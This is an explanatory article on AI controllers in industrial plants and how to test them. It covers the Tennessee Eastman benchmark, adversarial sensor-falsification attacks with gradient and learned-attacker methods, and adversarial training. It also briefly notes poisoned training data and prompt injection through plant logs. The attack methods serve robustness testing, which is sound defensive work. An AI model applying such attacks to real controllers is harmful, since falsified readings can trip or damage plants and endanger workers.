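# AI controllers in industrial control systems: digital-twin testing and United States law on critical infrastructure

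## Industrial control systems, AI controllers and digital twins

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that runs a factory, waterworks, pipeline or power grid. It is the main kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. OT also includes building automation and door-access systems. NIST, the United States standards institute, notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that OT is used in all sixteen sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure. Federal agencies operate some of that infrastructure, and private companies operate much of the rest.

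Most controllers in industrial control systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. Some plants now leave part of the decision to an AI controller, which is a learned model or AI agent whose output changes a setpoint, an actuator or the control logic, with or without a person approving each change. An error can break equipment or hurt people, so developers usually test such a controller on a simulated plant first. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant that is kept up to date with data from that plant.

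### One control loop

The basic unit of an ICS is the control loop. For example, a loop might keep a tank of water at 70 °C. The water is the process, meaning what the loop controls. A sensor measures its temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint of 70 °C, calculates a correction and sends a command to an actuator, in this case a valve on the heating pipe. If the water is too cool, the valve opens further and more heat reaches it. The sensor then takes a new reading and the cycle repeats. In other loops, the actuator might be a breaker, a switch or a motor.

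Conventional controllers work out the correction in simple ways. A hysteresis controller switches a heater on below one temperature and off above a somewhat higher one. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) handles continuous adjustments. If $e(t)$ is the setpoint minus the measured value, the command is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants and can trace any odd behaviour back to them. Neither controller can plan ahead. The formula has no term for future conditions, such as electricity being cheaper in three hours.

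Loops can also be nested. A slow outer loop may set the tank's target temperature to 65 °C for the afternoon, and a fast inner loop then moves the valve to reach it. NIST gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

### The layers of a plant

The inner loop usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer wired to the sensors and actuators. A supervisory system sits above the PLCs. When the equipment is spread over a wide area, as in a pipeline or a grid, this is a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Its control centre polls the field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send them new setpoints. A single-site facility, such as a refinery or a treatment works, more often has a distributed control system, which does a similar job for many local controllers.

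Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model, which numbers them from the physical process upwards. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with Australian, European and other partner agencies.

- **Level 0:** sensors, actuators and other field devices.
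- **Level 1:** PLCs and other local controllers.
- **Level 2:** supervision of one process or line, including SCADA, distributed control systems and operator screens.
- **Level 3:** supervision of the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings.
- **Levels 4 and 5:** enterprise and business networks.

NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC.

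The safety instrumented system's only purpose is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. It has its own sensors, logic and final actuators. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in those controls could not disable it. Some modern designs let the two systems communicate, which gives operators more information but makes the separation less complete.

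### Three roles for AI

An AI system can act as an adviser in this structure. It reads plant data and recommends an action, such as servicing a generator next month, and a person decides whether to take it. CISA describes one such predictive-maintenance system, which has read-only access to OT data. A bad recommendation can still do harm if an operator accepts it, but someone has a chance to catch it first.

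In the second role, the AI chooses setpoints and conventional controllers carry them out. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a working example on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network has two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge. Every 180 seconds, a learned agent picks one of three settings for each of the four, giving 81 possible combinations. The settings for a heat and power unit are off and two fixed temperature setpoints. The agent's choice overwrites the supervisory rules on the PLC, but the PLC keeps local control of the pumps and valves. The agent cannot shut down a heat and power unit that has run for less than three hours, because frequent starts wear the unit out.

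The Darmstadt system also has a fallback. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves a permitted band (45 to 85 °C during production), the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature returns to that band. The fallback keeps the plant running under ordinary automation, whereas a safety instrumented system may shut it down.

In the third role, the AI moves actuators directly, with no conventional control loop between its output and the valve, so it has to make decisions at the speed of the inner loop. Some newer PLCs can already run small pre-trained models, and CISA lists load balancing and holding a known safe state among their uses. CISA distinguishes only between passive systems, which make recommendations, and active systems, which influence control, and it warns that problems with an active system can escalate before operators notice. The second and third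 roles are both active by this definition, but the difference between them matters when interpreting test results, because a conventional controller may reject or smooth the setpoints an AI sends in the second role, but not the direct commands it sends in the third.

### Reinforcement learning and model predictive control

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, so as to raise the expected total

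$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In Darmstadt the state includes tank temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and which units are running. The reward combines energy and maintenance costs with penalties for water that is too cool and for switching machines on too often. The designers have to choose the weights, and if the penalty for cool water is too low, the agent learns to let the water go cold to save on gas. The agent learns by trial and error and makes poor choices early on, so training normally happens in simulation. Lademann and colleagues report that their simulator's energy totals over two days were within 6% of measurements for electricity and 5% for gas. The agent ran stably on the real network, though it performed markedly worse there than in the simulation.

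Model predictive control needs no learning. The controller carries a mathematical model of the plant, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, which predicts the next state from the present state $x_k$ and the control action $u_k$. At every time step it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}}\; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V(x_N)$$

subject to that model and to limits such as a maximum temperature. Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $V$ estimates the costs beyond the planning horizon of $N$ steps. The controller applies the first action of the plan, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. Since the limits are part of the problem, the method can guarantee that the plan respects them, but as Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the guarantee is relative to a particular model. A real tank that heats faster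 than $f$ predicts can overshoot a limit that the plan never touched. Reinforcement learning has more trouble with safety limits, and its strength is that a trained policy gives its answer without solving an optimisation problem each time. Many designs now combine the two, for instance by using a predictive controller as the teacher for a learned one.

### Why a wrong output is different here

An industrial controller uses the figures it calculates to set equipment such as valves, so a wrong figure can make a tank overflow or a pump run dry before anyone sees the error. Restoring a backup does not repair the physical damage, whereas a person can usually correct a wrong figure from an office program.

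A correct command can become wrong if it arrives late, because the process has moved on. Many industrial systems need responses within a fixed interval, which an AI model running in a distant data centre may not manage. Operators often cannot simply restart a machine, as they might in an office, because they may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. NIST accordingly ranks safety first among the security priorities for operational technology, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality, while office security programmes typically begin with confidentiality.

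Failures can also spread from one system to others. In one of NIST's examples, a fault disrupts the microwave link that a grid's SCADA system depends on, and operators can no longer monitor the equipment. A large generating unit then goes offline, and the imbalance leads to a blackout that could stop refineries and water treatment. The example doesn't involve AI, but an AI controller that switched off the wrong unit could cause the same kind of blackout.

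### What is real in each kind of test

These are good reasons not to experiment on working plants. People use several names loosely for the substitutes, so it helps to ask which parts of each one are real.

| Test environment | Controller | Plant | Continuing data link to one real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | Software | Mathematical model | No |
| Digital twin | Usually software | Model of one particular plant | Yes |
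| Virtualised controller | Control program on emulated hardware | Modelled, or left out | Not needed |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real device | Simulation running in real time | Not needed |
| Physical testbed | Real device | Real equipment, often at small scale | Not needed |

These types of test environment overlap. A digital twin can supply the simulated plant for a hardware-in-the-loop test. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) includes a testbed that runs a simulated chemical process with either physical or virtual PLCs. Virtualised controllers are quick to copy and reset, which suits them to testing software and communications. CISA recommends them when testers do not need to model physical effects. Hardware-in-the-loop tests add the behaviour specific to the actual device. Physical testbeds add real water or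 electric current, but most are small because they are expensive.

Calling a platform a "digital twin" does not establish that live data keep its model accurate. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh list twenty platforms under that name and class thirteen as virtual, five as hybrids with some physical hardware, and two as connected to real industrial assets. These classes are rough, since one of the virtual platforms does synchronise with physical devices. The Darmstadt simulator's builders calibrated it against measurements, which fits a model to a plant as it was at the time. As boilers lose efficiency and owners add machines, the model gap (the difference between how the model and the plant behave) grows unless the model is updated with fresh data. Even a well-maintained twin has some gap, which limits what any test in it can prove.

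### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can try several ways to make an AI controller do the wrong thing, and most do not require breaking into the controller itself.

- **Sensor readings.** The attacker changes the numbers on their way to the controller (false data injection) or plays back old, normal-looking ones (replay). The controller then responds sensibly to a plant that does not exist. If the false values stay within what the plant's monitors expect, the attack is stealthy.
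- **Commands.** The controller decides correctly, and the attacker alters its command or inserts another before it reaches the actuator.
- **Training data.** Poisoned examples teach the model a bad habit, which may show only under conditions that the attacker has chosen.
- **The model itself.** Someone with access to the stored model or the software that runs it can alter or replace it.
- **Text.** A language model reads instructions and data in the same form, so a sentence planted in a maintenance log or an email may work as an order. This is prompt injection.

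Attacks on readings and commands are older than AI controllers, and public ICS security datasets contain many recorded examples. A learned controller gives attackers a new target, because it may respond to an unusual combination of readings in a way that no engineer specified or foresaw.

A fallback helps only if the same attack does not also defeat it. The Darmstadt agent uses all the tank temperatures, and the middle buffer reading also triggers the return to rule-based control. Lademann and colleagues studied energy costs and did not test attacks, but the layout implies that falsified readings from one sensor could distort the agent's decisions and prevent the fallback from activating. A protective system with its own sensor would not share that weakness.

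CISA finds that language models mostly operate at Levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the plant, so malicious text planted in that data normally enters far from physical equipment such as valves. How far its effects can spread depends on whether the model has permission to write to the levels below.

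## Adversarial inputs in a simulated chemical plant

In a simulated plant, testers can search for the unusual combinations of readings that a learned controller handles badly. Many use the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel (1993) described in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

The simulated plant makes two liquid products, G and H, from four gases, A, C, D and E:

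$$\mathrm{A}+\mathrm{C}+\mathrm{D}\rightarrow\mathrm{G},\qquad \mathrm{A}+\mathrm{C}+\mathrm{E}\rightarrow\mathrm{H}$$

Both reactions release heat, and two side reactions produce by-products. The gases react in the first vessel, the reactor, and a condenser cools what leaves it. A separator then divides the stream into liquid and gas. A compressor returns the gas to the reactor, while the liquid goes to a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product. The feed also contains some inert gas, which would build up in the loop if the plant did not vent part of the circulating gas through a purge valve.

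A controller reads 41 measurements and adjusts 12 valves. Some papers, such as *Learning the Non-linearity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), count 52 variables because they add 11 of the manipulated variables to the 41 measurements. The control problem is hard partly because recycled gas carries a disturbance in the separator back to the reactor. The plant is also open-loop unstable, meaning that it drifts away from its operating point if nobody moves the valves. This is dangerous because a hotter reactor reacts faster and releases still more heat. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) disturbed the purge flow instead of a temperature to avoid risking a runaway.

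Simulated interlocks stop the plant when it crosses a hard limit. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) lists the interlocks for a revised version of the simulator. The plant shuts down at a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa above atmospheric, at a reactor temperature of 175 °C, or when the level in any of three vessels leaves its permitted range, which is 2 to 24 m³ for the reactor. An attacker who wants to stop production can therefore target the pressure, the temperature or any of the three levels.

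Downs and Vogel published a model of an industrial process for developing and evaluating control technology. Control researchers adopted it because it gave them a shared problem with many of the difficulties of a real plant. The simulator has built-in disturbances, such as the loss of the A feed or a sudden change in cooling-water temperature, so two laboratories can test different controllers against the same disturbances. It also has several operating modes. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which calls the process the de facto benchmark of the past three decades, uses three modes, with G and H produced in mass ratios of 50/50, 90/10 and 10/90.

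Security researchers also used simulators because they could generate their own attacks when public data was lacking. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh found too few public datasets based on real operational traffic and no standard dataset for comparing defences. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025) extends a modified version of the simulator code in which a tester can manipulate 25 sensors, 9 actuators and the configurations of 17 PID controllers.

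The Tennessee Eastman process is a plain simulator, not a digital twin. Research groups run versions of it with different time steps and underlying controllers, so shutdown times from separate studies are only roughly comparable.

### How an adversarial test runs

The tester begins by writing down what the attacker can see and change. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a typical specification. Training has ended and the policy no longer changes. The attacker can watch the states, actions and rewards, but has no model of the plant's dynamics and cannot alter the plant directly. What the attacker can do is falsify readings, each by no more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. If $x$ is the list of true readings and $\tilde{x}$ the list that reaches the controller, the limit is

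$$\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty=\max_i|\tilde{x}_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

This is a bounded form of false data injection, though a faulty sensor could produce similar errors.

The result depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. An attacker who can rewrite setpoints as well as readings has a far easier job. Testers also have to decide whether the attacker has a copy of the policy (white-box access) or can only observe its behavior (black-box access). White-box access is the more pessimistic assumption, and it lets the tester calculate harmful inputs directly.

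The next step is a baseline run without the attack. Alhazmi, an engineer at the chemical company SABIC, tested language models as plant supervisors without injecting any attacks or sensor faults, but his baselines show why this step matters. He ran two conventional controllers through 13 scenarios, each with three sequences of measurement noise. The basic controller let the plant shut down in 15 of its 39 runs, while a version with extra protective functions had no shutdowns. Someone who attacked the basic controller without running this baseline could easily attribute those 15 shutdowns to the attack.

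Testers should run the same attack on a conventional controller. PID loops act on false readings too, and if both controllers fail at the same point, the fault may lie in the plant's dependence on one sensor. Another comparison uses random noise of the same size as the attack, to separate the effect of a deliberately chosen error from that of any error that large.

The tester then searches for the falsified readings, within the agreed limit, that do the most damage. If the policy's weights are available, gradients can guide the search. Otherwise, the tester can train a second agent as the attacker or use a statistical search. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses a statistical search on Tennessee Eastman controllers, though it tests harsh operating conditions rather than a human opponent. It varies the plant's 21 standard disturbances together with sensor noise and sticking valves. It starts from 50 trials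 and fits a model to the outcomes, then uses the model to search for the boundary between conditions that a policy survives and those it does not, with a budget of 200 trials. *DEPLOY-RL* also trains about 500 policies, from 18 hyperparameter configurations and 28 random seeds, because two networks with the same design can fail under different conditions.

To measure the damage, the tester records whether the plant crossed a limit, by how much, for how long, and when it shut down. Alhazmi defines the shutdown time as

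$$\tau=\inf\{t: g(x(t))>0\}$$

where $x(t)$ here stands for the full physical state of the plant and $g$ becomes positive when the plant crosses any hard limit. He evaluates $g$ on the true state and not on the measured outputs. This matters even more in an attack test. If the attacker holds the pressure reading at 2,700 kPa while the real pressure climbs past 3,000, a score based on readings would record a safe run.

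Shutdown alone is a coarse measure, so a tester can also set an operating limit below the shutdown threshold and measure how far and for how long the plant exceeds it. A pressure that stays 20 kPa over this limit for three minutes would count as 60 kPa-minutes. The tester should also record valve positions, because a feedback controller can keep the temperature normal by steadily opening the cooling valve, which hides the problem until the valve is fully open. The process-control paper on frequency responses records the cooling valve alongside reactor pressure and product composition, and calls this effect the controller's masking behaviour.

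Finally, the tester retrains the controller on the attacks that worked and runs a new search, because the retrained policy may have learned to resist only those attacks and may have new weaknesses. It also helps to keep some test cases out of training. *DEPLOY-RL* splits its stress scenarios for this reason, and Alhazmi fixed his test scenarios in advance and developed his prompts on different ones.

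### One-step and iterated gradient attacks

Let $J(x)$ be a number that rises as the controller's output becomes worse for the plant. It could be the amount by which the controller closes the reactor's cooling valve. The gradient $\nabla_x J(x)$ lists how fast $J$ changes with each reading. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs in that list. It moves each reading by the full permitted amount, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

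$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied it to policies trained by reinforcement learning. It takes little computation because it needs only one gradient calculation. For a linear function, it gives the exact worst case. A neural network is not linear, so its gradient changes with the readings, and one large step can miss the most harmful point.

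Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses it in training a controller for power networks. With a step size $\alpha$, the sign version of the update is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)})\big)\Big),\qquad k=0,\ldots,K-1$$

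If a reading moves outside its permitted range, the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ returns it to the edge of that range. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.005$, a reading that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit after four steps. Later steps can still change the other readings.

If a tester defines $J$ as the squared distance between the controller's new action and its original one, $J$ has its minimum at the true readings. Its gradient there is therefore zero, and both formulas would leave the readings unchanged. Testers usually solve this by starting from a random point inside the permitted range.

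### A linear policy with 41 inputs

A small example shows how much a directed search can gain over random testing. Suppose a controller reads all 41 measurements, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and calculates a valve position $u$ from them with equal weights:

$$u=\sum_{i=1}^{41}0.1\,x_i$$

An attacker can shift every reading by at most 0.02, or 2% of its range. All the weights are positive, so the worst case is to raise every reading by the full amount:

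$$\Delta u_{\max}=41\times0.1\times0.02=0.082$$

If a change of 1 in $u$ takes the valve from closed to fully open, the attacker has moved it by 8.2% of its travel. If some weights were negative, the attacker would lower the corresponding readings instead, and the total would be the same.

Now suppose that a tester adds random errors within the same limit, independent of each other and uniform between −0.02 and 0.02. Each error has a standard deviation of $0.02/\sqrt{3}\approx0.0115$. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the output grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

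$$\sigma_u=0.1\times\sqrt{41}\times\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{3}}\approx0.0074$$

The worst case is about eleven times larger. With equal weights the ratio is $\sqrt{3n}$ for $n$ inputs, so it increases as engineers connect more sensors. Running the random test for longer hardly helps, because a million draws would probably not include one that moved the valve even half as far as the worst case.

The gap widens over time because fresh random errors average out. Over 100 control steps, the standard deviation of the mean output error falls to about 0.0007, while an attacker can hold the same false readings throughout and keep the valve 0.082 from its correct position. Random noise is a reasonable test of how the controller handles ordinary measurement error, but a poor way to find the most damaging attack.

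The attacker's effect depends heavily on how many sensors it can alter. In this example, altering one sensor can move the output by 0.002, less than a typical random error across all 41 sensors would, and altering four can move it by 0.008. A nonlinear model may not offer the same protection, since it can respond very sharply to one reading. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, attacked models that identify faults in Tennessee Eastman data. Changing one variable fooled the models nearly as often as the strongest gradient attack in the comparison, which had to change every variable.

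The calculation ends with the valve's movement. In a running plant, that movement changes the real temperature and pressure, the sensors pass those changes to the controller, and the loop may correct part of the error or amplify it. The tester has to run the simulator to find out which. A separate question is whether the plant's monitors would detect 41 readings drifting together.

### Attackers that plan ahead

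Gradient attacks of this kind find the worst reading for the present moment. However, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a perturbation changes the action, which changes the next state, so the effects compound over the run. An attacker could therefore do more damage with a small, well-timed perturbation than by causing the largest immediate error.

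One way to find such sequences is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning as well. The controller's policy stays fixed while a second policy $\nu$ picks the shift $\eta_t$ at each step, with the controller's losses as its reward:

$$\max_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\eta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $r_t$ is the controller's ordinary reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This attacker needs many trial runs in the simulator but no access to the controller's weights, because it learns from the results of its own interference.

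Early experiments with policies that act on video frames showed that the timing of an attack matters. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reported that a gradient attack on every tenth frame did little. It also tested attacks made only when the policy's estimate of future reward was high. A chemical plant has comparable moments, such as a change of production rate when a vessel is already close to its limit. A test that starts the attack only during steady operation would miss them.

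### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. At each stage an attacker perturbs the controller's readings, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller to earn as much reward as it can despite the interference. If $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

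In practice the inner minimum is only an approximation, because the attack used in training might not be the worst one available.

This kind of training can weaken a controller's response to real changes in the plant. The 41-input policy has a worst-case error of $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where the $w_i$ are its weights. Halving every weight to 0.05 would halve the error to 0.041, but the controller would also respond half as strongly to a real rise in temperature or pressure. A more flexible policy may achieve a better compromise, perhaps by relying on combinations of sensors that are harder to falsify, but such a compromise is not guaranteed to exist.

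Training can also fail outright. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes game-playing agents that performed so much worse under adversarial training that they failed to learn the game. An agent that loses whatever it does receives little information about which actions were better. If the attack is too weak, the agent learns almost nothing about resisting it. The voltage-control paper deals with this by running the first 1,000 training episodes without attacks and then attacking with a probability of one half in each episode.

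*Taming the Adversary* (2026) changes the reward for the attacker, a second agent that disturbs the system while the controller learns. Without restraint, the attacker tends towards disturbances so large that they dominate the training. The proposed method scores it on the ratio of the cost it causes to the size of its disturbance, so a modest disturbance that causes a lot of trouble scores higher than an enormous one.

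### Results against learned controllers

The most direct Tennessee Eastman experiment is in a doctoral thesis from Brunel University London, *Improving resilience in chemical plant under cyberattack by adversarial reinforcement learning* (Smith, 2025). Smith built a customised version of the plant in which one learned agent defended the process and another attacked it. Smith used two learning algorithms, one of which, deep deterministic policy gradient, allowed an agent to adjust plant variables continuously. The attacker's default goal was a shutdown, but it had different goals in other scenarios.

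The attacker usually won, most often by making the reactor pressure oscillate, which shut the plant down in slightly under three minutes. To do this, it usually manipulated setpoints and sensor readings together. Attackers trained with the other algorithm, deep Q-learning, sometimes disrupted the plant in as little as 25 seconds. The defender only occasionally kept the plant running longer. It had learned to do very little in ordinary operation, which avoided disturbing the plant.

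Those times are short compared with those for ordinary disturbances. In one of Alhazmi's runs, a change in feed composition brought the plant to its pressure limit after about six hours under the basic controller. The comparison is loose because the simulator versions differ and Smith's attacker could do much more than introduce the small reading errors of the 41-input example. Fast shutdowns are still a practical problem for slow controllers. *DEPLOY-RL* divides its episodes into three-minute steps, and a controller on that schedule would make at most one decision before a shutdown as fast as Smith's.

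The attackers behaved much the same whatever goal Smith gave them, so the results are better evidence of how easily this simulated plant trips than of an attacker's ability to pursue a subtle aim. Smith also writes that the test environment would probably need further theoretical verification before anyone used it on a plant. The result was more hopeful when the defender had a digital twin to predict future states, because the twin and the simulated plant diverged before the failure. Smith suggests that security staff could treat such a divergence, or the pressure oscillation, as a sign of an attack.

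Adversarial training did better in a simulated wind farm. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tests controllers that steer turbines to raise the whole farm's output. The experimenters trained some controllers with procedurally generated noise and others alongside learned attackers, which could coordinate and time errors across several sensors. Under the worst attack, the selected adversarially trained controller still produced 7.9% more power than the baseline. The controller trained on procedural noise lost 39%, which was worse than not steering the turbines at all. A wind farm has nothing like a reactor that can overheat, and the experimenters used a small standard case because larger farms would have required too much computation. Still, the difference between the two training methods is what one would expect from the linear example.

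Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things*, studied an attacker with less information. They trained a controller for a simulated industrial system and gave the attacker recordings of the controller at work. The attacker used these to estimate the reward the controller was trained to maximize, then used the estimate to plan attacks during and after training. The attacks succeeded more often as the control model became more accurate. Keeping the weights secret would not have stopped this attacker, and improving control performance may reduce security somewhat.

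*Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) tested a controller that updates itself during operation, using a linear model of the Tennessee Eastman process with eight states, four inputs and ten outputs. The study measured regret, the extra cost compared with the best fixed controller chosen in hindsight. Regret stayed within the predicted bound in both attack scenarios. This bound limits the accumulated cost of an attack, but it does not guarantee that the pressure will stay below 3,000 kPa at every moment. A linear model also describes the plant well only near one operating point.

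Many other security studies of the process test detectors, which raise an alarm or name a fault but do not move valves. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, compared attacks and defences on three such neural networks. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, set a learned attacker against a group of detectors and retrained the detectors on each new attack it found. They claim superior performance on the Tennessee Eastman process and a water-treatment testbed. Their loop of attack and retraining is the same general procedure, but a good detector does not make a controller safe. The detector may raise the alarm while the controller keeps acting on the false reading, and in Smith's simulation the operators would have had three minutes or less to respond.

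### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can pass a test and leave the weakness in place if the attack used in the test was badly matched to it. Suppose the designer of the 41-input policy rounds every reading to the nearest 0.01 before the controller uses it. Very small changes don't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the one-step attack no direction to move in. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it and compute the gradient from the original weights. Raising each reading by 0.02 still raises each rounded reading by 0.02, and the valve moves by the same 0.082 as before.

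*ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for controllers that learn an internal model of their surroundings, notes that how strong earlier defences looked often depended on how researchers evaluated them. It recommends testing with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Testing a retrained controller this way means searching again for attacks on the final version, with enough computing time to find new ones.

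By that standard, the evidence for defences is thin. Smith's defender mostly failed against a learned attacker. The wind-farm controller held up well, but the plots of its performance show it facing an attacker from a different training scheme, the same attacker that beat the controller trained on noise. An attacker trained from the start against the final controller would be a stricter test. In the 2017 experiments on video-frame policies, a retrained agent also resisted perturbations larger and smaller than those in its training, but the same one-step method generated them all, so the agent may have learned to resist only that method. In robotics, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found that adversarial training gave inconsistent protection.

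Repeated attacks and retraining cannot fully establish that a controller is robust, since a search that finds no successful attack may have been too weak. An alternative is to prove a bound that holds for every disturbance up to a given size, whether or not an attacker knows how the controller works. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies this approach to a neural network that imitates a predictive controller in a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The example allows a disturbance of up to 0.001 in total size across the four chemical concentrations at each half-minute step.

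Part of the argument rests on how fast errors can grow. If $f$ gives the next state of the reactor from its state $x$ and control input $u$, the reported constants mean that

$$\|f(x,u)-f(x',u')\|_2\le1.11\,\|x-x'\|_2+0.05\,\|u-u'\|_2$$

for any two states and inputs in the region considered. If the network's output differs from that of the original controller by 0.1 mol/L, the next state can differ by at most 0.005 mol/L. A designer can then check whether the original controller left enough room for an error of that size. Errors in the state are more troublesome. Under identical inputs, the bound allows a difference of 0.01 to grow to 0.028 after ten steps, so a guarantee over a long run needs feedback that brings the states back together.

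The bound is only as reliable as its constants, which the researchers estimated numerically, and it applies to the model of the reactor. It covers disturbances to the chemicals themselves but not false readings, which enter the control loop at a different point. A designer who wants protection against false readings has to include them in the proof. The example reactor has four state variables, while the version of the Tennessee Eastman process that Alhazmi used has 50.

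## Learned controllers that reached real plants

Learned controllers already run some real industrial equipment. Their developers relied on staged trials and limits on the controller. Two cases have enough public detail to compare. In Japan, a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa sets two valves on a distillation column. Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind have used learned controllers to cool Google's data centres and later, in an experiment, two commercial sites.

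| | Distillation column, Yokkaichi | Google data centres | Two commercial cooling sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | Since January 2022 | Announced in August 2018 | Three-month test at each site |
| What the AI sets | Two valves | Cooling equipment, every five minutes | Setpoints and on/off choices, every five minutes |
| Constraints | Rule-based limits, plus the plant's interlocks | One set in the cloud, another on site | 59 on actions, 24 on sensor readings |
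| Who or what can take over | Operators, using the ordinary control system | Operators or automatic failover | Google, the building-management company or automatic handback |
| Reported result | About 40% less steam than manual control | About 30% better energy efficiency than before | 9% and 13% less energy than rule-based control |
| Source of the figures | Yokogawa and the plant's owner | Google and DeepMind | Google, DeepMind and the building-management company |
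| Published test with hostile inputs | None | None | None |

### A distillation column in Japan

The column is in a chemical plant at Yokkaichi that belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The plant heats the column with waste heat from other processes and makes up the difference with steam. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a sudden change in air temperature disturbs the column. An unsteady liquid level can spoil the product.

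PID loops and model-based control had not managed this well enough to run unattended, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The coverage, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

The AI took over those two valves. It sends valve positions, not setpoints, to the plant's distributed control system, so it fills the third of the roles described earlier, and no conventional loop smooths its decisions. Yokogawa (2022) calls it the first AI to control a chemical plant's outputs directly, based on the company's own survey. Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018, then tried it on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated vinyl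 acetate plant in 2020. The Yokkaichi project started that August.

### From the simulator to the valves

Engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the algorithm learned in it by trial and error. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that about 30 learning trials were enough. Sakura says the simulator also drew on actual plant data, but neither he nor Yokogawa describes a continuing data link to the plant, so it was probably not a digital twin.

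Testing in the simulator could have caught a controller that let the level drift, or a badly weighted reward that led the controller to save steam but make a worse product. Engineers could also try disturbances they would never risk on the real column. They could not find errors in the simulator this way, because the controller had learned from it.

Engineers next ran the controller on past operating data to check whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Real readings contain noise and odd combinations that a simulator may leave out, so this test can reveal a controller that reacts wildly to them. However, it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the AI's choices, because the recorded readings reflect what the operators did. If an operator opened a valve by 2% and the AI would have opened it by 4%, the next reading shows only the result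 of the 2% change.

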